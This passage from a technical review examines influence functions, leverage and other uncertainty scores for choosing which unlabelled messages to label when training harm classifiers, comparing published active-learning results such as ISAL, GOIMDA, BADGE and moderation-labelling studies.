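The loss-based version tries each possible label and keeps the lowest score. It slightly beat the model's own confidence when the label was "male", but both did worse than chance when the label was "attractive". A developer could not have known in advance which version to use.

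Grünefeld and colleagues tested how well the squared gradient length identifies wrong answers from four language models. Its AUC was 0.52 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Asking the models whether their own answers were right gave AUCs of 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. The variance of the output, p(1 − p), needs no gradient and gave 0.60 on both. Combining the variance with the squared gradient length raised the TruthfulQA AUC to 0.63.

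The gradient score failed on factual recall, even though it is a reasonable estimate of uncertainty about the parameters. On small synthetic classification problems, its rank correlation with a far more thorough calculation was between 0.44 and 0.99, and using the Hessian hardly improved the correlation. A model can firmly learn a wrong answer. Its parameters are then well determined, so no score of this kind can detect the error.

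Other comparisons suggest that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors call for different scores. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distance between features was better at detecting unfamiliar medical images, while model confidence was better at detecting errors. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mahalanobis distance was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, while ensemble disagreement predicted errors less well than other scores from the same ensemble. In a comparison of about fifteen methods in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the last-layer Laplace approximation ranked first at detecting very unfamiliar inputs but sixth at active learning.

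The Hessian may not be the reason Laplace approximations detect unfamiliar inputs well. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports better detection after replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. On seven tabular datasets, *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found that simple baselines designed for each task matched the uncertainty methods at detecting errors and beat them on unfamiliar inputs. A developer should therefore try confidence and feature distance first, and add leverage only if it finds errors that both miss.

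### When support scores mislead

Many labels can support a wrong prediction. If annotators misread the policy and mark 90 of 100 harmless messages as harmful, the leverage for that type is 1/(100 × 0.09) ≈ 0.11, far below type B's. The Hessian depends on the model's predictions and is the same whether the labels are right or wrong.

The labels behind a prediction may also be irrelevant to the input. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly judged a film review to be negative. Removing a single training example, a negative review, would have reversed the prediction. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common. A person who read the most influential examples could notice this mismatch, but leverage and a count of influential labels would not reveal it.

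Wrong labels also do more damage than missing ones. In *Datamodels*, flipping the predictions on half of the test images required removing up to 250 chosen training images per test image, but mislabelling 35 was enough. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that changing fewer than 2% of the labels could always flip a prediction in the simpler classifiers they studied. A prediction that stays the same when labels are removed may still change if a few labels are wrong.

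Leverage also misses support that comes from pretraining. A classifier might handle threats in Portuguese well because its underlying network learned Portuguese from web text, even if every labelled threat is in English. Its leverage for Portuguese could still be high. The nearest direct evidence comes from Grünefeld and colleagues. They trained a classifier on posts from 20 online newsgroups, then computed the Hessian from only some of the topics and measured uncertainty on a scale where 1 would match the full Hessian. When they computed the Hessian from computing posts alone, the relative uncertainty was 0.28 for computing and 1.88 for the discussion groups. The model had learned from both, but the topics left out of the Hessian looked poorly supported.

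*RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and initialisation affected the quality of its predictions and uncertainty estimates more than other design choices did. Before buying many labels to fill an apparent gap in the labelled data, a developer can label a small random sample of examples from that gap and check whether the classifier is already accurate on them.

The opposite error is harder to catch. A new kind of harm may produce almost the same features as harmless text, for example when people selling drugs use ordinary words as code. If the network represents these messages as it represents type A, their leverage is 0.04, their distance to labelled data is near zero, and heads trained on the same features agree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that such methods check whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input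 itself is new. They cannot avoid errors when new and familiar inputs have overlapping features, and a model usually can't learn which features would separate the new inputs without seeing some of them. User reports and randomly chosen messages can supply those examples, so part of the labelling budget should be spent on them regardless of their support scores.

### From low support to priority

Low support doesn't by itself make an input worth labelling, as with requests in a language that no user writes. A more useful score estimates the damage that errors on a group of similar inputs would cause:

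priority = frequency in use × cost of an error × chance of an error.

Leverage can be used to roughly estimate the last factor. If m is the distance between the logit and the threshold for blocking a message, and s is the square root of the leverage, then the chance that the correct logit lies on the other side of the threshold is Φ(−|m|/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives an invented example with the threshold at a logit of zero. It assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a harmless message and a loss of 20 to missing a reference to self-harm.

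| Group | Messages per 100,000 | Logit | Leverage | Chance of error | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-security questions | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 1 | 12 |
| A language few users write | 10 | 1 | 4 | 31% | 1 | 3 |
| Coded references to self-harm | 50 | −1 | 1 | 16% | 20 | 159 |

The rare language would rank first by leverage alone, but it ranks last under this formula. When damping is weak, its exact value also matters less than it does for leverage, because the chance of an error can't exceed 50%. For an unlabelled group with a logit of 1, reducing the damping from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the leverage tenfold but the chance of an error only from 38% to 46%. Strong damping still has a large effect, since a value of 1 would lower the chance to 16%.

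The estimated chance of an error is subject to all the failures described above, so the developer should compare it with the error rate on a random sample from each group. How serious each kind of error is is a policy decision, and missing a threat needs a separate value from blocking a nurse's question about overdoses. A rare kind of message can quickly become more frequent once attackers discover that it gets through, so the developer has reason to set a minimum frequency for severe harms.

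*Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as low loss on a set of unlabelled target inputs, which offers another way to account for frequency. If the developer draws that set from live traffic, common messages automatically count for more. Multiplying each message's loss by the harm an error on it would cause would also account for severity.

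## Scoring inputs that have no label yet

An influence estimate for a new example starts from the gradient of its loss, and that gradient depends on the label. Inputs in the pool have no labels yet, so a developer who wants to rank them by expected benefit has to fill in the labels somehow, and different ways of doing so produce different rankings.

In the toy classifier, a new type-B label moves the logit by an estimated 0.5, up or down depending on which label the human chooses. When a prediction is confident, a label that contradicts it moves the logit more than one that agrees with it.

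*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis. Average influence falls with distance from the decision boundary. At any given distance, though, most inputs have low influence and a few, mainly ones the model misclassifies, have high influence. The gap between these two groups widens with distance. Some of the most valuable inputs to label are therefore ones the model confidently misclassifies, which a developer can't identify without the labels.

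### Why the model's own predictions cancel out

In *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, Xu and Kazantsev (2019) proved that the obvious way to score unlabeled inputs cannot rank them under cross-entropy loss. Averaging the influence over the possible labels, weighted by the probability the model gives each label, produces the same score for every input.

Let p(y|x) be the model's probability for label y on input x. The loss is Ω(θ) − log p(y|x), where Ω is the regulariser. The proof takes four steps:

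1. The probabilities of all the labels sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero: Σ ∇p(y|x) = 0.
2. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, it follows that Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = 0.
3. The average gradient of the loss is therefore just ∇Ω, which doesn't depend on x.
4. Influence is linear in the gradient, so the average influence on any quantity f is −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇Ω for every input.

Without a regulariser, this constant is zero. The result holds for any number of classes and any choice of f, including the loss on a validation set. It also holds for a reward model, which assigns probabilities to the two possible answers to a comparison.

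In the toy classifier, a new label moves the logit by +0.02 or −0.02 for type A and by +0.5 or −0.5 for type B, with equal probability. The average shift is 0 for both types, even though A has 100 labels and B has four. Squaring the shifts before averaging preserves this difference in support, giving 0.0004 for A and 0.25 for B. The signed shifts also cancel when the odds are uneven. If the model put the chance of harm at 90%, a "harmful" label would pull the logit up with strength 0.1 nine times in ten, and a "harmless" label would pull it down with strength 0.9 once in ten. The average would again be zero.

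Averaging scores over the model's own predictions doesn't work even with exact retraining. Xu and Kazantsev trained a logistic regression on 50 sentences from film reviews and scored 500 others, both by influence and by retraining with each possible label. When they averaged the retraining scores this way, the differences between sentences were so small that numerical noise in training could have changed their order.

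The result makes sense if we assume the model's probabilities are correct, because the next label should then, on average, move the model in neither direction. To predict an improvement, the developer needs some information about where the model is wrong.

### A common form for the remedies

For a harm classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted chance of harm and y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If f is the validation loss and η(x) is the logit on input x, the estimated reduction in validation loss from buying the label is

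alignment × (p − y), where alignment = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇η(x).

If the developer believes the true chance of harm is q, the expected reduction is alignment × (p − q). Setting q = p gives zero, which is the constant-score result without the regulariser. Most of the remedies use a value other than p for q.

The table applies them to two invented inputs. Both have an alignment of 1, so the validation loss falls if their logits fall. The outside estimate of the chance of harm is 0.5 for the first input and 0.7 for the second.

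| How the missing label is treated | Unsure input, p = 0.6 | Confident input, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chance of each label | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Predicted label | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Best case | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Worst case | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Outside estimate | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average squared influence | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Every treatment except squared influence ranks the confident input first, apart from the tie in the first row. With an alignment of −1, they would all rank the unsure input first. The reasons differ. The best-case score for the confident input assumes that the model is wrong about it, while the predicted-label score assumes that the model is right, so the new label will do little damage.

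### Squared influence and regularity tangents

Eaton also observes that expected influence is generally zero because positive and negative effects cancel, and proposes squaring the influence before averaging over labels. For a two-class model, the average squared effect on validation loss is p(1 − p) × alignment². The average squared effect on an input's own logit is p(1 − p) × leverage², which gives the toy classifier's 0.0004 and 0.25.

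With several validation examples, a developer can either add up the effects and square the total, or square each effect and add up the squares. Suppose the validation set has one harmful and one harmless type-B message, and a new type-B label lowers the estimated loss on one by 0.25 and raises it on the other by 0.25. The squared total is 0 because the effects cancel, while the sum of squares is 0.125. The sum of squares is more informative, but it requires an inverse-Hessian product for every validation example, whereas the squared total requires only one.

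Eaton acknowledges that squaring gives the same credit to a label that makes the model worse as to one that makes it better. The result measures how much a label could change the model's predictions, so it is closer to a measure of support than to a forecast of benefit. It is also more sensitive to damping than leverage is. For type C, which has no labels, the average squared shift is 25 with damping of 0.1 and 2,500 with damping of 0.01.

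Eaton's own proposal, the regularity tangent, needs only one inverse-Hessian product for the whole pool. Let s be the strength of the regulariser and ρ the gradient of the penalty that s multiplies. The derivation used for influence functions then gives the effect of s on the trained parameters:

dθ/ds = −H⁻¹ρ.

Multiplying this vector by the gradient g of a candidate's loss gives the rate at which that loss would change if the developer strengthened or relaxed the penalty. Because the Hessian is symmetric, this rate is also the candidate's influence on the penalty. The acquisition score is the square of the rate, averaged over the possible labels. Eaton hypothesises that labelling the inputs whose predictions vary most as the model overfits or underfits would stabilise the model most.

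The toy classifier suggests a problem with this method. With a penalty of θ², ρ is 2θ, so a parameter at zero has a tangent of zero. Types A and B both have a logit of zero, so both score zero despite their different support. If three-quarters of each type's labels were harmful and the penalty were weak, the tangent would be about 25 times as large for B as for A, as it should be. But type C would still score zero, because it has no labels and the penalty holds its parameter at zero. In a real network, inputs share parameters, so the failure is unlikely to be this complete. Eaton demonstrates the method only on a polynomial with six coefficients fitted to six points, and postpones the active-learning experiments.

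### Best case, worst case and equal chances

A developer can score an input by assuming it will get the most helpful label, assuming it will get the least helpful one, or treating all labels as equally likely, instead of averaging over the model's predictions. Suppose the toy validation set contains one harmful message of each type. A new label would raise or lower the validation loss by an estimated 0.01 for type A and 0.25 for type B. The best-case score ranks B first. The worst-case score ranks A first because a type-A label can raise the loss the least, so a developer who used this score would keep requesting labels that barely change the loss. Treating the labels as equally likely gives both types a score of zero, since the model already assigns the labels equal probability.

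Xu and Kazantsev compared these options on an artificial dataset whose ten initial labels were chosen to mislead the model. Choosing by uncertainty took 230 queries to reach 96.6% accuracy, and 170 of those queries were in the two clusters that had caused the confusion. Choosing by influence, with each possible label treated as equally likely, picked almost the same points as a version that used the true labels. It reached similar accuracy with far fewer labels, even counting the 53 in its validation set. The worst-case version began with the points farthest from the correct boundary.

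The advantage mostly disappeared on real data. On images of letters and on film-review sentences, no version that a developer could use in practice beat random choice or uncertainty sampling consistently. On the film reviews, even the version that used the true labels began to lose test accuracy after about 600 queries, while its validation loss was still improving. Each round had selected labels that suited one validation set.

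Xu and Kazantsev also tried goals that need no validation labels, such as reducing the model's uncertainty (entropy) about the pool. They again used the true labels to find the selections that best achieved this goal, and those selections gave the worst test accuracy. A model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

They also suggest, but did not test, softening the model's predictions by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, a 95% chance of harm becomes 81%. A developer would start with a high T, when the model is least reliable, and lower it as labels accumulate. Softening treats the model as overconfident everywhere, so it still doesn't show which confident predictions are wrong.

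### Using the predicted label

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*, describe ISAL, a method that uses the model's top prediction as the missing label. They first tried an expected gradient, which combines the gradients for the K most probable classes, each weighted by its probability. They then used influence to estimate which images would most reduce the loss on a labelled reference set.

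The ISAL paper tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with the image network ResNet-18. Training began with 1,000 random images, and each round added 1,000 more. The table shows test accuracy (%) for ISAL, several variants and two baselines. The core-set method chooses images that are far apart in the network's features.

| Method | 3,000 images | 5,000 images | 9,000 images |
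|---|---|---|---|
| ISAL with the predicted label (K = 1) | 67.72 | 81.24 | 89.26 |
| Expected gradient over all classes (K = 10) | 62.26 | 72.28 | 83.03 |
| ISAL without the inverse Hessian | 67.54 | 80.54 | 88.60 |
| ISAL with the labelled training data as reference | 67.12 | 80.11 | 88.71 |
| Core-set | 67.66 | 79.93 | 88.61 |
| Random | 67.55 | 77.77 | 86.50 |

With K = 10, the expected gradient covers every class, so Xu and Kazantsev's result applies and the ranking should contain no information. In practice, the ranking did worse than random choice, so what remained after the cancellation was apparently misleading. Liu, Ding and colleagues noticed part of the same effect: the gradients for the two most probable classes sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel when averaged.

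ISAL looks good compared with random choice, but two details weaken the case for influence. First, the reference set was the test set, so test labels guided the selection. Replacing it with the labelled training data cut ISAL's lead over the core-set method at 9,000 images from 0.65 points to 0.10. Second, removing the inverse Hessian cut the lead by about as much, and without it the method simply searches for images whose gradients resemble those of the reference set.

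Using the predicted label also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a harmless message a 99% chance of being harmful, ISAL calculates an upward pull of 0.01, but the true label would produce a downward pull of 0.99.

*Enhancing Prediction Performance through Influence Measure* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the predicted label in a different way. It treats the unlabelled input as a validation example with that label and estimates how much the loss on it would change if each training example were altered slightly. An input scores highly if small alterations to most of the training data would change the prediction. The score therefore measures how firmly the training data support the prediction more than how much labelling the input would help. It also depends on the square of the loss gradient for the predicted label, and that gradient shrinks as confidence rises.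 Other things being equal, a prediction made with 60% confidence scores 1,600 times as high as one made with 99% confidence, so confident errors would again be near the bottom of the list.

### Choosing the most beneficial label

*Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (Xiao and Liu, 2024) starts with the best-case score. It computes the influence of every possible label on validation loss and ranks each input by the influence of its most helpful label. It then adds the input to the training set with that label, without a human checking whether the label is correct.

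Xiao and Liu's main experiment used logistic regression on nine datasets. Each run began with 300 labelled examples and added ten per round for ten rounds. They also trained models on the same selected inputs using the inputs' true labels, which is the version that matters to a developer who pays human labellers. In the table of final test accuracy (%), "margin" means choosing inputs whose two most probable labels have the closest probabilities. BADGE is a batch method described below.

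| Dataset | Random | Margin | ISAL | BADGE | Best-case choice, true labels | Best-case choice, most helpful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 65.15 | 69.72 | 67.98 | 67.45 | 70.92 | 71.31 |
| Bank | 67.77 | 73.84 | 64.41 | 74.92 | 66.45 | 78.07 |
| Diabetic | 58.41 | 65.34 | 61.38 | 64.16 | 68.31 | 71.28 |
| CelebA | 82.06 | 81.23 | 84.71 | 81.19 | 83.03 | 85.50 |
| Musk_v2 | 78.33 | 79.11 | 77.72 | 78.48 | 77.34 | 81.06 |
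| Wine | 46.31 | 47.30 | 47.15 | 46.87 | 48.23 | 49.92 |
| Waveform | 81.10 | 82.26 | 79.40 | 81.21 | 83.74 | 84.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.92 | 56.95 | 53.91 | 56.44 | 55.92 | 58.33 |
| MNIST | 80.93 | 83.72 | 79.35 | 84.24 | 86.12 | 86.68 |

With true labels, best-case selection beat both random choice and margin on six datasets. It tied with random choice on CIFAR-10 and did worse than random choice on Bank and Musk_v2. Margin, which needs only a forward pass, beat random choice on eight datasets. ISAL did worse than random choice on five.

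The influence methods also used a labeled validation set, which the other methods did not have. On six of the datasets, this set held a fifth of all the data, while the models trained on only 400 examples. "Zero human annotation" refers only to the pool. A developer with a large trusted set could train on part of it instead, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The most helpful label differed from the true one for between 7 and 22 of the 100 selected inputs, yet using it raised accuracy on every dataset. The toy classifier shows how this can happen. If the validation set contains one harmful type-B message, "harmful" is the most helpful label for every new type-B message, including the harmless ones. The method transfers information from the validation set into the training labels. In a harm classifier, this would add labels that contradict the written policy, and they would be hard to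 defend to anyone who later checked the data.

### A second opinion from an ensemble

GOIMDA, a method by Yao and colleagues, aims for low loss on a chosen set of target inputs and uses a separate ensemble to estimate missing labels. The developer trains the main network on all the labelled data and several other networks on different subsets of it, with different random starting values. GOIMDA uses the average prediction of these other networks as an estimate of the true probability of each label, for both the candidates and the target inputs, so the target inputs don't need human labels.

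The resulting score is goal alignment times prediction bias:

[∇Gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇η(x)] × [p(x) − q(x)].

Here G is the loss on the target inputs, p is the main network's prediction and q is the ensemble's. An input scores highly only if changing its logit would lower G and q differs from p in the direction of that change.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the bias factor helps in a simulation they repeated 200 times. They trained logistic regressions with 20 features, starting from two labels and choosing from about 50,000 inputs. Accuracy rose fastest when they computed the bias from the true parameters, which no developer would know, and almost as fast when they used the ensemble's estimate. It rose more slowly when they ignored the bias, but still faster than when they chose inputs at random.

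They counted the labels needed to reach a given test accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows the medians of four trials.

| Test accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

GOIMDA and BALD were almost equal up to 90%. At 95%, GOIMDA needed 28% fewer labels than BALD and about a quarter as many as random choice. GOIMDA also clearly led on handwritten letters, but the two methods performed similarly on film review sentiment.

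These are the most favourable results for influence-based selection in this group of studies, but the networks were tiny. The MNIST network had hidden layers of 392 and 128 units and about 360,000 parameters, compared with 42 million trainable parameters in Min and colleagues' reward model. GOIMDA also selected one input at a time for labelling and updated the main network and the ensemble after each new label. With ten ensemble members, reaching 1,150 labels means training eleven networks roughly a thousand times each.

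The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of influence either. BALD estimated uncertainty using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, while GOIMDA used ten extra networks. Yao and colleagues did not test disagreement among those ten networks as an acquisition score, which would have shown whether the influence calculation adds anything to the ensemble.

The toy classifier suggests that averaging the ensemble's predictions could even lose information. Suppose each ensemble member leaves out one type-B label. Two members then see one harmful label out of three and predict 33%, while the other two see two out of three and predict 67%. Their average is 50%, the same as the main model's prediction, so the prediction bias is zero and GOIMDA gives type B a score of zero. The spread between 33% and 67% would have revealed type B's weak support, since the equivalent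 predictions for type A are 49.5% and 50.5%.

The prediction bias is also close to zero wherever the ensemble makes the same errors as the main model, but the formula does not require q to come from an ensemble trained on the same labels. For a harm classifier, q could come from a larger language model that is given the policy, and the prediction bias would then measure how much the two models disagree.

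### Why the top of the list fills with near-duplicates

Xu and Kazantsev prove that the estimated effect of buying a batch of labels is exactly the sum of the labels' individual effects. They use this to justify buying labels for the highest-scoring inputs, which does maximize the estimated effect for a given batch size. But the sum is exact only because the approximation ignores interactions between labels. For example, two copies of a message have the same gradient and the same score, so if one ranks first, the other ranks second.

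Xu and Kazantsev found that summed scores for batches of ten still correlated strongly with the results of retraining, even though the model started with only 50 labels. However, they formed those batches by sliding a window along a random pool, and a batch taken from the top of a ranking is likely to contain more repetition.

In the toy classifier, four more type-B labels raise the Hessian entry from 1 to 2 and lower the leverage from 1 to 0.5. Suppose another type, D, has ten labels, half of them harmful, which gives it a leverage of 0.4. A developer who ranks the pool once and buys 20 labels will buy all 20 for type B, which lowers B's leverage to 0.17 but leaves D's at 0.4. If the developer updates the scores after each choice, B gets 13 labels and D gets seven, and both end with a leverage of about 0.24.

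### Updating the Hessian within a batch

The updates don't require any labels, because the curvature that an example adds to the cross-entropy loss of a logistic regression depends on the prediction p and not on the label. After the developer provisionally adds an input x, the leverage of any other input x′ becomes

leverage(x′) − w c² / (1 + w × leverage(x)),

where w = p(1 − p) and c = ∇η(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇η(x), which measures how much the two inputs overlap. For two type-B messages, w is 0.25 and both c and the leverage are 1, so the second message's leverage falls from 1 to 0.8. For inputs that share nothing, c is zero and the leverage stays the same.

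A developer can pick the highest-scoring input, update the scores of the rest, and repeat until the batch is full. Each pick takes one inverse-Hessian product, plus one dot product for each remaining candidate, which is practical for a linear head on a frozen network. The update assumes that the model's predictions stay the same until the real labels arrive, so it becomes less accurate as the batch grows.

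Fisher-information methods apply the same idea to the whole pool. The Fisher information of an input is the curvature that its label is expected to add, which for a harm classifier's logit is p(1 − p) ∇η∇ηᵀ. *ActivePusher* (2025), a paper about robots that learn to push objects, uses a method of this kind called BAIT. It looks for the batch that minimises

trace(F_batch⁻¹ F_pool),

where F_batch is the total Fisher information of the selected inputs and F_pool is that of the pool. If F_batch also includes the existing labels, the trace is the total leverage remaining in the pool, with each input weighted by p(1 − p).

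This criterion accounts for how common each type of input is. For the toy classifier, it reduces to the sum, over types, of the number of messages of that type in the pool divided by the number of labels for that type. If type A is 22 times as common as type B, the first 17 new labels go to B, raising its total from 4 to 21. After that, A also gets some of the new labels, even though it already has 100.

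The criterion differs from the Fisher goal that did badly in Xu and Kazantsev's experiments. That goal rewarded labels for reducing the Fisher information of the pool itself, which a model can do just by becoming more confident.

### Demanding diversity directly

BADGE (Ash et al., 2020) doesn't need a Hessian. For each input, it uses the model's predicted label to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's last layer. It then picks inputs one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an input's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. A duplicate of a chosen input has a distance of zero, so BADGE can't pick it. Uncertain inputs have longer gradients and tend to lie farther apart, so the method favors both uncertainty and diversity. Like ISAL, BADGE tends to miss confident errors, because their gradients are short.

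BatchBALD extends BALD to whole batches. As *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) explains, it takes the joint entropy of the predictions for all the inputs in a batch and subtracts the average entropy of each model's own predictions. Suppose two of an ensemble's four classifiers put the chance that a message is harmful at 99% and the other two put it at 1%. The message's BALD score is 0.92 bits. For a batch of two copies of the message, the BALD scores add up to 1.84 bits, but the BatchBALD score is only 0.98, so the second copy adds 0.06. If the second input is instead a message on which the classifiers that agreed about the first are split, one at 99% and the other at 1% in each pair, the BatchBALD score is the full 1.84 bits.

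Developers can also add random noise to the scores before ranking the pool, or choose a varied subset of the high-scoring inputs. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues that these methods have settings that depend on the dataset, and that a developer who collects labels only once cannot tune them. Earlier research recommended a single default amount of noise, but the paper's experiments did not support it.

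In Xiao and Liu's experiments, choosing diverse inputs made little difference. BADGE beat random choice on eight of the nine datasets, but margin, which ignores repetition, beat BADGE on seven. Batches of ten may be too small for repetition to matter much, and those datasets probably contain fewer near-copies than a stream of chatbot requests, where many people try the same jailbreak. Yao and colleagues expect redundancy to hurt GOIMDA if it selects the top-ranked inputs together, and leave a batch version to future work.

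### Scoring the selection method instead of the input

Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, avoid having to score unlabelled inputs by computing influence only after people have labelled them. Their system, FractAL, divides each batch among several selection methods, such as random selection and the core-set method. Once the developer has retrained the model on the labelled batch, FractAL computes the average influence of each selection method's labels on validation loss. Methods whose labels lowered the loss get a larger share of the next batch.

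The shares can change quickly. Suppose three methods each start with a third of the budget. The first method's labels lower the validation loss, the second's have no effect, and the third's raise it by as much as the first's lowered it. The new shares are then about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. FractAL smooths the results over several rounds and reserves about one label per batch for every method, so that a poor early result doesn't permanently exclude a method.

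Gupta and Lopez tested FractAL on CIFAR-10, where it chose among random selection, the core-set method and ProbCover, which selects inputs that represent the pool. FractAL reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for random selection. ProbCover alone reached 71.2% and the core-set method alone 58.7%, but a developer would not have known in advance which to use. Across seven tasks, FractAL always matched or beat random selection, while each of the five earlier methods for choosing a strategy did worse than random selection on at least one task.

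This use of influence does not need estimates as accurate as those needed to rank the pool, because every label is known and averaging over a group reduces noise. But it still requires a labelled validation set and several rounds, and on CIFAR-10 it improved on random selection by less than one percentage point.

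## Choosing what to label for harm classifiers

No published study appears to have used influence estimates to choose new messages for people to label, trained a harm classifier on those labels, and compared it with one trained on a different selection. Liu and colleagues tested ISAL on photographs. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence functions, in place of a human annotator, to revise the labels of texts in hate speech datasets. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) uses gradient similarity to find unsafe examples already in a training set.

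Of the methods that researchers have tested on harmful text, BADGE is the closest to influence estimation because it compares last-layer gradients, though it doesn't use a Hessian. The rest of the evidence is about targeted labelling in general, but it is still relevant to influence because it shows when targeted methods can outperform random selection and where they fail.

### Early results with rare harms

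In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated active learning on Wikipedia comments and tweets that people had already labelled. They built pools of 20,000 texts with 5%, 10% or 50% abuse, hid the labels, and revealed them 50 at a time. Each run started with 20 texts from a keyword search. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive texts that are flagged).

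With uncertainty sampling, a small pretrained language model needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 it achieved with all 20,000 labels. On the Wikipedia pools where 5% or 10% of the texts were abusive, it needed 100 to 150 fewer labels than with random sampling. The advantage was smaller when half the texts were abusive.

Much of the gain probably came from balancing the classes. A random sample of 200 texts from a pool with 5% abuse includes about ten abusive texts, whereas uncertainty sampling moved the labelled set toward an even split. Kirk and colleagues caution that the abuse in these datasets is mostly explicit, which may make it easy to learn from few examples. They also point out that texts with uncertain model predictions may take people longer to label or distress them more, so halving the number of labels may not halve the annotators' time or distress.

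Harmful content is much rarer on live services. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's moderation system at the time. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. To test targeted labelling, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of live traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The targeted selection combined random samples with samples that scored above a threshold or close to 0.5. The table shows how often the labelled samples were harmful.

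| Category | Random choice | Targeted choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

At these rates, 6,000 random labels would include about two hateful threats, while 6,000 targeted labels would include about 40. Targeted labels also improved the classifier more than random labels did in all eight categories, by up to a factor of ten in the rare ones. The size of the gain in the rare categories is uncertain, though. The validation set had about 5,500 samples of live traffic, and if the team drew them at random, only about five would have involved self-harm.

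The experiment also doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed, because labelling the highest-scoring texts finds many harmful ones without it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses that simpler rule because hate speech is rare. The rule's weakness is that it finds more of the kinds of harm the classifier already detects.

### A few hundred expert labels at Google

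*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google chooses advertisements for policy experts to label. A language model first labels a large set of ads as, for example, "clickbait" or "benign", based on a written description of clickbait. An algorithm then clusters the ads with each label separately and looks for clusters that overlap. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to the experts. The developers fine-tune the model on some of the expert labels, evaluate it on the rest, and repeat the process.

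They measured agreement between the model and the experts by Cohen's kappa, which equals

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each task.

| Task | Model size | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
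| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Krause and Chang report using 450 expert labels for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one, so these experiments used about 220 and 400 times less data. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which they publish no detailed results.

The comparison did not include random selection. The two sets of labels covered different ads and came from different labellers. On the curated ads, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.59 for the simpler task and 0.41 for the harder one, while the experts' kappa with one another was about 0.8. Krause and Chang report that they need label quality above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Better labels could therefore account for much of the improvement.

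A random sample with expert labels would probably have done badly, since fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait and a sample of 450 would include about four at most. A more informative comparison would have had the same experts label ads chosen only because the first model scored them as likely clickbait. The evaluation ads also came from the curated set, so the kappa values measure performance on confusable ads and are little evidence of performance on ordinary ones.

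### Human and AI labels on TikTok comments

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) did include random choice. The researchers collected 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants. A language model first narrowed the collection to 25,974 comments about immigration. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these, and the researchers reserved 1,200 for development and testing. Each active-learning run began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds.

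None of the four methods tested (entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE) reliably beat random choice, whether the labels came from people or AI. Entropy came closest. Averaged over four base models, its final macro-F1 (the mean of the two classes' F1 scores) was 1.6 points higher than random choice with human labels and 0.2 points higher with labels from GPT-5.2.

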